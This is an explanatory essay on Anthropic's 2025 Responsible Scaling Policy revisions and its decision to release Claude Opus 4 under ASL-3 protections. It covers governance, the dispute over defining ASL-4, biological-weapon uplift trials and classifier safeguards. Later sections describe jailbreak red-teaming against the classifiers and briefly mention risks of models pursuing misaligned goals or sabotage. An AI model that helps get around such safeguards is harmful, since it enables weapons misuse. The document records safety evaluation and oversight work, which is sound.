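# Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy revisions and the decision to release Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3

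## How the policy worked in 2025 and who made the decisions

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a set of rules that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, wrote for itself, with stronger protections for models that have more dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 and revised it twice in 2025, on 31 March and 14 May. On 22 May, eight days after the second revision took effect, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the stricter "ASL-3" protections. Anthropic (2026) describes the RSP as a voluntary framework, so how much it constrained the company in 2025 depended largely on who applied the rules, who could rewrite them and whether anyone outside could check.

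### The if-then rule

The policy's central rule is that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, Anthropic must have certain protections in place before it releases that model or trains a stronger one. METR, a non-profit that works on AI safety, introduced this type of policy in 2023.

The policy's "if" condition is a Capability Threshold, a level of ability that Anthropic sets in advance. The relevant threshold for Opus 4 was CBRN-3, which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines it as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The policy compares this help with what the same people could do using the online resources available in 2023, given funding and up to a year.

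The "then" in the policy's if-then commitments is an AI Safety Level (ASL) Standard, a numbered set of safeguards. The numbering is modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, according to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). Until October 2024, "ASL" could also refer to a model. Since then it has referred only to safeguards, so Anthropic can apply ASL-3 to a model without first establishing that the model needs it, as it did with Opus 4.

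Each level has a Deployment Standard, which deals with misuse of a deployed model, and a Security Standard, which deals with theft of the model.

| | Deployment Standard | Security Standard |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-2 | Training to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse, published model cards, a bounty for reported jailbreaks | Likely to stop most opportunistic attackers |
| ASL-3 | Robust to persistent attempts at catastrophic misuse, with several layers of defence, monitoring and fast repair | Highly protected against most attackers, including organised criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but not against states that target the company |

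Separate deployment and security standards make sense because someone who misuses Claude has to go through a service where filters can block an answer, while someone who steals the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it up) can run it without filters. Some thresholds require only one of the two standards. For example, AI R&D-4, the threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, requires ASL-3 security and a written case about the risk of the model pursuing its own goals, but not the ASL-3 Deployment Standard.

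Both ASL-3 standards specify goals more than measures. The deployment standard requires Anthropic to run red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to break the safeguards, and to show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent dangerous help. The policy doesn't specify how many hours of testing are required or set a passing score. It is a little more concrete about security, where Anthropic expected that 5–10% of its employees would have to work on security or closely related work.

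On its page of policy updates, Anthropic gives these effective dates for the versions up to the release of Opus 4:

- **Version 1.0**, 19 September 2023: the original policy.
- **Version 2.0**, 15 October 2024: a major revision that introduced Capability Thresholds and the reports described in the next part.
- **Version 2.1**, 31 March 2025: new thresholds, and the end of one earlier promise.
- **Version 2.2**, 14 May 2025: a narrower list of the insiders against whom ASL-3 security must protect.

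A full rewrite, version 3.0, replaced version 2.2 on 24 February 2026.

### From first test to release

The decision procedure dates from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, and the changelog for the 2025 revisions lists no change to its main steps. The procedure begins with a preliminary assessment to determine whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through full testing. A fourfold rise in effective compute on tests in the risky domains counts as notable, meaning the model performs as well as the older one would have if Anthropic had trained it with four times the computation. Six months' worth of finetuning and better prompting techniques also counts. Anthropic measures these improvements in calendar time because it has no better metric. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of the policy, can order full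 testing even if a model meets neither threshold. If none of these conditions applies, testing stops, and the policy prescribes no document for this step.

Full testing, called the "comprehensive assessment", has four parts. Staff first map the likely routes to catastrophe, then test the model on the relevant skills. They also try to draw out as much of the model's ability as they can, using versions without safety training, because refusals could hide an ability that a jailbreak or theft of the model would expose. Finally, they informally forecast how much results might improve before the next round of testing. The whole assessment should ideally take about a month.

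The result is a Capability Report, which argues that the model is far enough below each threshold. It goes to the chief executive and the RSO, who make the final decision. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, the company's Frontier Red Team wrote the report, a separate Alignment Stress Testing team critiqued it, and both texts went to the RSO and the chief executive. Different training snapshots of the models did better in different domains, so as a precaution the report included the scores that any snapshot had achieved.

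The most important part of the design is probably how it handles unclear evidence. If Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below the threshold, it must act as though the model had passed it, even if nobody has proved that the model is dangerous. The policy allows for the possibility that this could go on for some time, with models that are not demonstrably close to a threshold but that the company cannot clear either. Opus 4 was such a case. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company could not rule out the need for ASL-3 and was applying it as a precaution.

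Once Anthropic treats a threshold as passed, it must run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model does not need the stricter ASL-4 safeguards. It must also write a Safeguards Report for each required standard, arguing that its protections meet that standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether to approve the safeguards. Approved safeguards must be re-approved at least once a year.

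If the safeguards are not ready, the same two people may approve interim measures that give "the same level of assurance", such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. Failing that, Anthropic must withdraw the model or, if the gap is in security, delete the weights. It must also pause training any equally capable model until ASL-3 security is in place. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

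After each decision to proceed, and before acting on it, the chief executive and the RSO share the decision, the report and any feedback with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside the company's management. Neither the board nor the LTBT votes at this stage. In the system card, Anthropic describes all four as overseeing the process, which is loosely true. The board can presumably overrule the chief executive, but the RSP only requires that it receive these materials. Internal teams and outside experts comment on the reports, generally to improve later rounds. Anthropic wrote that it would "likely" ask for their views before making high-stakes decisions.

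Critics objected to this concentration of power as soon as version 2.0 appeared. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepts that nobody can specify the exact safeguards years ahead, but argues that this makes the procedure matter more, and that the procedure is little more than two executives deciding. Stein-Perlman's more ambitious alternative is strong third-party auditing. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected, under the heading *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, that the "if" now depended on the personal judgment of the two office-holders rather than on tests specified in advance.

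Anthropic argues in the changelog that preset tests can miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve them in advance. That seems right, but the change makes the policy harder for outsiders to check. They could in principle have seen a model cross a preset line. It is much harder to check whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold, particularly since version 2.0 also dropped the old requirement of a sixfold safety buffer. Outsiders lost less than this suggests, because version 1.0 already let Anthropic decide after the fact that a test had been too conservative, as the same LessWrong critic points out.

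### The office-holders and the power to amend

In spring 2025 the chief executive was Dario Amodei and the RSO was Jared Kaplan, both co-founders. Anthropic named Kaplan, its chief science officer, as RSO on 15 October 2024, the day version 2.0 took effect. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer, who had held the post for the previous year.

The board had four members. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* lists them as of May 2024: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei (the company's president), Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital, and Kreps, whom the Trust had appointed. The next director, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, joined on 28 May 2025, six days after the Opus 4 release.

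The Trust had three members: Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson. Anthropic identified Shah as its chair in June 2025, when it announced that Richard Fontaine was joining. Bahl and Robinson served from the Trust's founding in 2023 until January 2026, according to Anthropic's announcement of their successor. Two other founding trustees, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, had already left.

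Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose changes to the policy. The board, on which Amodei also sits, approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can only advise. The board does not vote on whether to release a model. Anthropic must publish the new text before it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

When Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* raised the complaint that the company could update the RSP at any time, a spokesperson disagreed and pointed to this procedure. The procedure includes no waiting period, and everyone who can propose or vote on a change is an executive or director of the company. Two provisions give Anthropic further latitude. The RSO or the chief executive decides how to read the text where it is unintentionally ambiguous. And if a rival passes a threshold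 without comparable protections and so creates a serious risk for the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, provided it acknowledges the overall risk and presses the US government to regulate.

The Trust does have indirect influence, because it elects some of the directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it holds a special class of shares for this purpose, and its members have no financial stake in the company. Under the plan described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its share of a five-member board would rise from one seat to three. Obsolete, citing TIME, reported that the third seat was due by November 2024, but in spring 2025 the Trust had filled only one seat out of four. Its appointees became a majority only in 2026, when Anthropic added Vas Narasimhan to the board, so they could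 not have outvoted the other directors on the 2025 revisions. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without its consent, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raises the worry that the unpublished terms may leave it with little real power.

### Checks from outside

Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its Capability and Safeguards Reports when it released a model. It also promised to notify an unnamed "relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than ASL-2 protections, but this gave the government no right to object.

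The stronger promise was that a third party would review, roughly once a year, whether Anthropic had followed its own procedure. The reviewer could confirm that a Capability Report existed and reached the right people, but would not judge whether its argument was good.

Anthropic's page of policy updates, whose entries run to August 2026, does not list the promised annual review. However, AIWI, an organisation concerned with whistleblowing at AI companies, mentions in passing that Anthropic gave information about its internal reporting system in an "RSP review with METR". It is unclear whether this was the annual review.

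Anthropic published a self-review in October 2024. It found four lapses: a round of tests was finished three days late, a set of autonomy tests was changed without a matching policy update, some tests lacked standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and tests in one domain were not built to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for admitting these lapses, but they are the kind a company finds easy to admit. Staff could report breaches anonymously, but those reports went to the RSO. Complaints about the RSO's own conduct could go to the board.

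Later versions of the policy partly addressed the critics' objections with requirements that did not apply in 2025. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes cases in which the board and the Trust must approve a risk report, or an independent party must review it.

### Judging a revision

Because there is so little outside checking, readers mostly have to judge a revision from the texts and the dates. Three questions help, and the October 2024 changes show how to apply them.

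Readers can judge a policy revision by whether it drops something the old version covered, whether the company disclosed the change where readers would look for it, and whether the old rule was about to constrain the company. In 2024 Anthropic removed protection against distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training on its outputs, from the ASL-2 Security Standard, and it disclosed the removal in the changelog. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six just after it had missed the three-month deadline. It had a decent reason, because the short cycle pushed teams towards frequent tests over thorough ones. But a company will usually have a decent reason for a change, so the timing is worth checking separately.

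## Version 2.1: new thresholds and a withdrawn promise

Version 2.1 took effect on 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before Anthropic released Opus 4. Anthropic describes the changes as minor on its page of policy updates, and most only added detail. They added a second threshold for weapons and replaced the single threshold for AI research with two. But Anthropic also withdrew a 2023 promise to define each safety level before training models that needed the level below, and Opus 4 would have been the first real test of that promise.

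### The threshold for expert weapons programmes

Version 2.1 added a weapons threshold concerning experts, CBRN-4, and renamed the version 2.0 threshold, which concerns novices, CBRN-3. Anthropic defines CBRN-4 as the ability to substantially improve the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes that already have expert teams, for example by designing new weapons or removing technical barriers. Its working definition covers only biology. Under that definition, a model reaches the threshold if it would let people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists come close to matching a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

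ASL-3 safeguards would make little sense for a model past CBRN-4. The ASL-3 Security Standard doesn't cover attacks by states that target the company, on the grounds that the model wouldn't add much to their ability to do harm. But one past CBRN-4 would, by definition, add a lot. Anthropic therefore expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 deployment and security standards, but it hadn't written either standard and left the details to "a future update".

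### One research threshold becomes two

Version 2.0 had a single threshold for AI research, which a model could reach either by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic or by dramatically speeding up AI progress. Version 2.1 split this into two thresholds, AI R&D-4 for automating the researcher's work and AI R&D-5 for dramatically speeding up progress.

Anthropic defines "dramatic acceleration" as two years of normal progress in one, and it kept the arithmetic from version 2.0. The unit is effective compute, as in the rule for when a model needs full testing. To estimate the normal rate between early 2018 and early 2024, Anthropic multiplied three yearly growth factors:

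- 4.2x from using more computation to train models;
- 2.8x from more efficient algorithms;
- 3x from improvements made after the main training run.

Because the factors multiply, a developer that uses 4.2 times as much computation and gets 2.8 times as much out of each unit has about 11.8 times as much effective computation, and the third factor brings the total to about 35x a year. Two years at that rate give 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounds to about 1,000x. Anthropic would consider AI R&D-5 reached if it observed or projected that much growth within one year in the world's most capable model.

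The 3x factor is an informal estimate, and squaring the total magnifies any error in it. Two years of progress would come to about 550x if the true factor were 2x and about 2,200x if it were 4x, so the 1,000x figure is accurate only to an order of magnitude. In practice, Anthropic planned to rely on a much easier check. If a model couldn't handle a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours, that ruled out both research thresholds.

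The safeguards changed too, and here the wording matters:

| | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Automating an entry-level researcher | ASL-3 security required; protection against states expected | ASL-3 security required |
| Dramatic acceleration | ASL-3 security required; protection against states expected, especially here | ASL-4 security required; a higher standard possible |
| Written case about models pursuing misaligned goals | Expected for both | Required for AI R&D-4, expected for AI R&D-5 |

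Version 2.1 kept ASL-3 as the minimum security for an automated researcher (AI R&D-4). Anthropic had also said in version 2.0 that it expected to need protection against state-level thieves, which is how version 2.1 describes ASL-4 security, but it removed that statement. Anthropic raised the minimum for dramatic acceleration from ASL-3 to ASL-4. It also made the written case for AI R&D-4 a firm requirement. That case has to identify the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels.

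On paper, the revision strengthened the policy more than it weakened it, but dropping the expectation of defences against states was a real loss. A state that stole a model past AI R&D-4 could run as many automated researchers as its computers allowed, and in October 2024 Anthropic had thought this probably called for such defences. The changelog mentions only "additional detail" on the required safeguards and gives no reason for the change.

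The detailed definition of the researcher test in version 2.0 called for judging it by "performance on representative tasks". Version 2.1 also removed those words, and it doesn't say how to judge the test. The omission seemed more important in February 2026, when Anthropic reported that ruling out AI R&D-4 with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

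### From 2023 to the withdrawal

When Anthropic wrote its first policy, it didn't think it could sensibly specify safeguards for models several generations away. Instead, it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and so on up the scale. Anthropic gave a more exact deadline elsewhere in the policy. Before continuing to train any model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests, it would define the capabilities that called for ASL-4, along with "warning sign" evaluations designed to go off before a model became that dangerous.

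It is less clear whether the promise also covered the ASL-4 safeguards. The policy's overview table mentions only capabilities and evaluations. But Anthropic explained in a footnote that an ASL number primarily refers to a set of safety measures, and on that reading it seems hard to define ASL-4 without specifying them. The 2023 policy did include a rough sketch of these measures, under which stealing the model should be prohibitively costly even for a state with help from a significant number of employees, and outside auditors should verify the protections. Anthropic guessed that such security would take new research and several years of planning, which is probably the best argument for defining it early.

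Version 2.0 kept part of the promise. Anthropic promised to add thresholds for ASL-4 and to test any model that exceeded the ASL-3 thresholds against the new ones before deploying it. This moved the deadline from training to deployment. Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests in advance when it gave up preset tests altogether. The October 2024 changelog explains that general change, but not how it affected the promise about ASL-4.

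Five months later, in version 2.1, Anthropic added the missing thresholds and openly withdrew the rest of the promise. It wrote in the changelog that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment to define the next level's evaluations by the time it developed models at the current level. It said that thresholds don't naturally come in groups that match the levels, so the commitment would add needless complexity. Instead, it promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it.

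The stated reason has some merit, since the thresholds require different standards. Anthropic attached only a security standard to AI R&D-4 but expected CBRN-4 to require both ASL-4 standards. That is a reason to stop sorting evaluations by level, but Anthropic could have done so and still promised to publish warning-sign tests for each threshold in advance.

Under the new deadline, a company could wait until a model is about to reach CBRN-4 before describing the safeguards. That would leave little time for work that, by Anthropic's own guess, takes years. Developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it, after much of the training is done. The 2023 scheme dealt with this by setting its tests to trigger early.

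Anthropic stated the withdrawal plainly in the changelog at the back of the policy. The summary on its updates page lists the new weapons threshold, the split research threshold and the commitment to reconsider the list, but doesn't mention the withdrawal. The page links to a redline, a copy with every change marked, for version 2.2 but not for version 2.1.

### The argument over whether Anthropic broke its word

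The change got little public attention until 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4. Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, reported that the company had released a model under ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4, contrary to the 2023 promise. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed what an ASL was. This only partly answered the report, because Anthropic still promised thresholds for ASL-4 in that revision and didn't announce the end of the older commitment until March 2025.

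After publication, Anthropic contacted Lovely again to say that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely added this to the article and clarified that a redline linked from the updates page discussed the change. Lovely also narrowed the charge to say that the thresholds existed but the policy did not include the warning-sign evaluations Anthropic had promised with them. One reader commented that the article should also say that Anthropic had replaced the old commitment with a new one and recorded this in its changelog. That criticism seems fair, and the word "quietly" in Lovely's headline describes the updates page better than the policy document.

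Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team but posts in a personal capacity, replied more bluntly on the Effective Altruism Forum, calling the charge false. Hubinger wrote that the policy clearly specified the ASL-4 thresholds, naming CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against both before release. He was right about CBRN-4, but AI R&D-4 requires only ASL-3 security. The research threshold that requires ASL-4 is AI R&D-5. The numbering makes this mistake easy, and even a senior member of staff who worked on these assessments made it.

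Most of the disagreement arises because "defining ASL-4" could mean three different things. Version 2.2, the policy in force when Claude Opus 4 was released, had the same threshold definitions as version 2.1.

| | Promised in 2023 | Position when Anthropic released Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for ASL-4 | Before further training of models that triggered the ASL-3 tests | Defined, as CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 |
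| Warning-sign evaluations | By the same deadline | Not in the policy, though Anthropic ran tests of its own choosing |
| ASL-4 safeguards | Arguably, by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3 | One line on security against states; the rest left to a future update |

Hubinger was right about the thresholds and Lovely about the evaluations, but neither said much about the safeguards. These seem the most serious gap, because a threshold limits a company only if crossing it obliges the company to do something specific.

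Even for thresholds, the 2023 deadline was tied to training rather than release, so whether Anthropic met it depends on how far it had trained Opus 4 by the end of March. A reader of Obsolete's article on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that Anthropic might not have technically broken the promise, since it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 only as a precaution. This defense is weak because Anthropic designed the 2023 tests to trigger below the level of real danger, and so to catch models that it couldn't clear.

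Anthropic's better defence is that it had replaced the 2023 policy through its own amendment procedure before it released Opus 4. This answers the accusation that it broke the rules in force, but not Lovely's wider complaint that a commitment isn't worth much if the company can withdraw it shortly before it applies.

### Version 3.0 gives up on ASL-4

Anthropic never published the future update. When it announced version 3.0 in February 2026, it wrote that it had intentionally left ASL-4 and beyond "largely undefined" until it knew more about such models. This explanation omits the 2023 policy's deadline for defining ASL-4.

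Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. In place of higher ASLs, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe. The existing ASL-3 protections remain as a minimum for models that could help novices build chemical or biological weapons.

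Versions 2.1 and 3.0 differ most clearly at the highest thresholds. For CBRN-4, version 2.1 anticipated ASL-4 standards for both deployment and security. For the nearest equivalent in version 3.0, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats. For AI R&D-5, version 2.1 required ASL-4 security at minimum. Version 3.0 keeps the test of two years' progress in one, but Anthropic itself now plans to carry out ambitious security research, log and monitor its AI development closely, and publish risk reports that outsiders review. Security strong enough to stop states has moved to the list of recommendations. Version 3.0 also drops the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher from the table. The closest successor to that threshold concerns AI systems with the access and ability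 to commit sabotage.

Anthropic gives three reasons. First, it found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but the results don't prove that the risk is high. Second, the US government had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the higher requirements. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

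The third reason is the strongest, though Anthropic's example overstates it. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND's judgment that SL5, the top level on RAND's scale of model security, is "currently not possible". But version 3.0 recommends security roughly equal to SL4, one level down, for its own upper thresholds. Anthropic also says it could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to comply easily, and chose not to because this would have defeated the purpose. That is to its credit, but a demanding definition written in 2025 would have let outsiders see exactly what the company was giving up in 2026.

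Anthropic had amended version 3.0 four times by July 2026. It clarified that the research threshold refers to doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity, and that it can still pause development whenever it chooses. It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. It also revised the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research. Anthropic does not mention a return to ASL-4 in its summaries of the four updates.

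Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the most important change is that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. He also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic says it can't make. Earlier versions already had an exception for reckless competitors, but version 3.0 makes the condition general. Anthropic now undertakes to follow the stricter recommendations only if it can be confident that its rivals are doing the same.

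## How Claude Opus 4 came to be released under ASL-3

Anthropic began preparing for ASL-3 before it thought any of its models needed it. In February 2025 it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the first test results were complicated enough that the team testing the model and the team critiquing its report argued over them for several rounds. In one trial, people with access to the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.1 times as high as plans by people who had only the internet, but every plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic concluded that the model was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ASL-2, but it saw "a substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.

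After that launch, Anthropic decided to put its next top model under stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. In its activation report, it says it wanted the protections ready early and expected to improve them through use. It tested snapshots of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 throughout their training. Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan made the final decision, and on 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

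### The evidence on biological weapons

CBRN-3 covers four kinds of weapon, but Anthropic ran its own tests only for biological risks, where its greatest concern is pandemics. It relied on the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute for analysis of chemical weapons. It relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological weapons, and that agency shares only high-level results with Anthropic.

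The most direct evidence came from another planning trial. Groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. The Opus 4 group's score was 2.53 times the internet-only group's, a ratio Anthropic calls "uplift".

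Anthropic had judged that uplift of 2.8x or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5x or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's result was therefore within the acceptable range, and all the participants again made critical errors, but Anthropic decided that the result was too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3. That seems right, because such a small trial can't measure uplift precisely. Anthropic gives both averages as plus or minus 13 points, and at the extremes of those ranges the ratio could be as low as 1.3x or as high as 6.3x.

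| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8x or less is acceptable; 5x or more adds significant risk | 2.53x | 1.70x |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions on biological weapons | Expert level on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Questions on laboratory skills | Human level on all four sets | Three of four | Close to human level on three |

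The virology tasks gave more cause for concern. They test whether a model can work through the long process of acquiring a pathogen, including design and laboratory protocols. Opus 4 scored above the threshold for positive evidence of ASL-3 on one task and in the uncertain range on the other. Anthropic wrote only that these results increased its level of concern.

Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also spent three days questioning the models. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. The US and UK institutes also tested it before release, but Anthropic did not include their findings in the system card.

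Readers can't measure progress since 3.7 Sonnet by comparing its system card with the new one. Anthropic first published an uplift of 2.1x for 3.7 Sonnet, but Deloitte's updated grading put it at 1.53x. Anthropic also reported a virology score of 69.7% for that model, yet in the new system card it describes Sonnet 4's lower scores as a slight improvement on its predecessor, so the task or the scoring must have changed.

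### Why Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2

Anthropic's case for Sonnet 4 relies largely on its similarity to 3.7 Sonnet, which the company had already cleared. Deloitte's experts found the two Sonnet models similar and Opus 4 clearly more capable. Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70x was well below the 2.8x threshold, although the trial used an earlier snapshot that was probably less capable than the released model.

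The virology tasks are the weak point in the case for keeping Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic wrote that the model remained below the line that rules ASL-3 in. But to keep a model under ASL-2, Anthropic has to show that it is far enough below the threshold. Scores below 50% would have supported this, and Sonnet 4 scored above 50% on both tasks. It also beat the expert average on a separate multiple-choice virology test, which Anthropic set aside as saturated because 3.7 Sonnet had already passed the expert score.

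The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic could rule out CBRN-3 for Sonnet 4 or other models less capable than Opus 4. He argued that the evidence was too weak, particularly since models already outperformed virology experts on some of the best available tests. He thought the same doubt applied at least as strongly to other companies, and credited Anthropic with explaining its reasoning more openly than they did.

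Greenblatt's objection seems strong, because a company that clears each model for resembling the last one could pass a threshold in small steps. Anthropic warns of this "frog-boiling effect" when discussing a different biology test. The real difference between the two Claude 4 models justified more concern about Opus 4, but it didn't by itself show that Sonnet 4 was safe enough for ASL-2.

### How Anthropic ruled out ASL-4

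Although Anthropic had not written the ASL-4 safeguards, it could still check whether Opus 4 needed them by testing it against CBRN-4, the threshold for helping state weapons programmes. It used three kinds of evidence:

- **Creative biology questions.** Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and 3.7 Sonnet 0.41. Anthropic had no clear passing score and treated the result as weak evidence.
- **Computational biology tasks.** The models scored clearly below the rule-out line on four of six tasks. On the others, a substantial share of answers scored above it, though Anthropic found that models could do well on some tasks by recalling or looking up published work.
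- **Expert questioning.** One specialist spent two days with versions of the model that lacked safety training, and found it about as capable as 3.7 Sonnet.

This evidence is thin, and it again includes a comparison with an earlier model. The conclusion is still plausible because CBRN-4 is such a high threshold. A model that makes critical errors when helping novices is unlikely to enable a team of junior biologists to match a world-class state programme.

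Anthropic had better evidence about Opus 4's ability to do AI research. The model solved an average of 16.6 out of 42 difficult software problems, below the cut-off of half, and did worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on one set of research tasks. All the Anthropic researchers surveyed agreed that it could not do the work of an entry-level colleague. It did pass the cut-off on a data-cleaning task, and Anthropic then stopped using that task to rule out dangerous ability. In the system card, Anthropic calls the entry-level researcher threshold "ASL-4 autonomy", which may help explain Hubinger's mistake about it.

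### How far the decision was precautionary

In its announcement, Anthropic acknowledges that it must raise its protections when it can't clear a model. It later makes ASL-3 sound optional, writing that it had "proactively decided" to launch Opus 4 under that standard, that it had not yet determined whether the model required it, and that its policy allows it to use a higher standard than it is sure it needs.

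In a footnote to version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic writes that it may be unable to rule out the risk and "thus choose" stronger safeguards, but the main text requires them in that case. Once Amodei and Kaplan concluded that they could not clear Opus 4, Anthropic had to meet both ASL-3 standards to release it.

Anthropic chose to start work on the ASL-3 protections before the test results required it, which was probably the most useful precaution it took. Otherwise, it could have had a finished model, no adequate safeguards and strong commercial reasons to read the evidence generously. It also had discretion over whether the evidence cleared Opus 4, since the policy sets no fixed score. The uplift result was below the limit Anthropic itself considered acceptable, so a less careful company could have argued for ASL-2.

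"Precautionary" therefore fairly describes the early preparation and how Anthropic read the evidence, but it is misleading if it suggests that the company went beyond its policy. Anthropic also said in the announcement that it might remove the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had "not surpassed" the CBRN-3 threshold. The policy is stricter. It allows a return to ASL-2 only if the model is sufficiently far below the threshold, so a model just short of it would not qualify.

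### The deployment safeguards

The main new protection was a set of classifiers, which are separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material as it appears. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable requests. Slower and more powerful classifiers look for misuse afterwards. Anthropic also pays outside researchers who report universal jailbreaks and hires firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for exemptions from some of the blocking, and Anthropic vets them before granting any.

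These protections mainly target universal jailbreaks, because Anthropic believes that a novice would need detailed help over weeks or months, which such jailbreaks would reliably provide. Anthropic isn't trying to stop someone from extracting a single, commonly available fact. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, according to a footnote in the activation report, although the announcement describes them as blocking CBRN information generally.

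In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of the internal document, Anthropic argues that these measures were sufficient. The policy requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic interprets this to mean that it must identify the most likely routes to harm and put "significant obstacles" in the way. It acknowledges that stricter readings are possible but argues that they would impose burdens out of proportion to their benefits. Demanding perfect protection would be unreasonable, but significant obstacles do not necessarily make a system robust, and Anthropic was interpreting a standard that it had to meet itself.

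The best evidence came from a public challenge in which people tried to get an earlier system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Those four each spent an estimated 33 hours or more, with an average of 50. Their answers usually contained less detail than those of an unprotected model, although Anthropic notes that participants tended to move on once they had a passing answer.

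Anthropic acknowledges that this evidence is limited. The classifiers it released with Opus 4 were smaller than those in the challenge and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to defeat. They also covered a different kind of weapon. In automated tests, the near-final version blocked 98.3% of a collection of earlier attacks, compared with 93.1% for an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of human testing. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the classifiers would block new attacks.

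Anthropic's case therefore depends heavily on repairing its classifiers quickly. In one experiment, it used half of its data on past attacks to generate similar examples and retrained a classifier on them. The success rate of attacks in the other half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took less than an hour, though deploying a new classifier could take days. The retrained classifier blocked 21.5% of one set of harmless biology questions, up from 17.9%.

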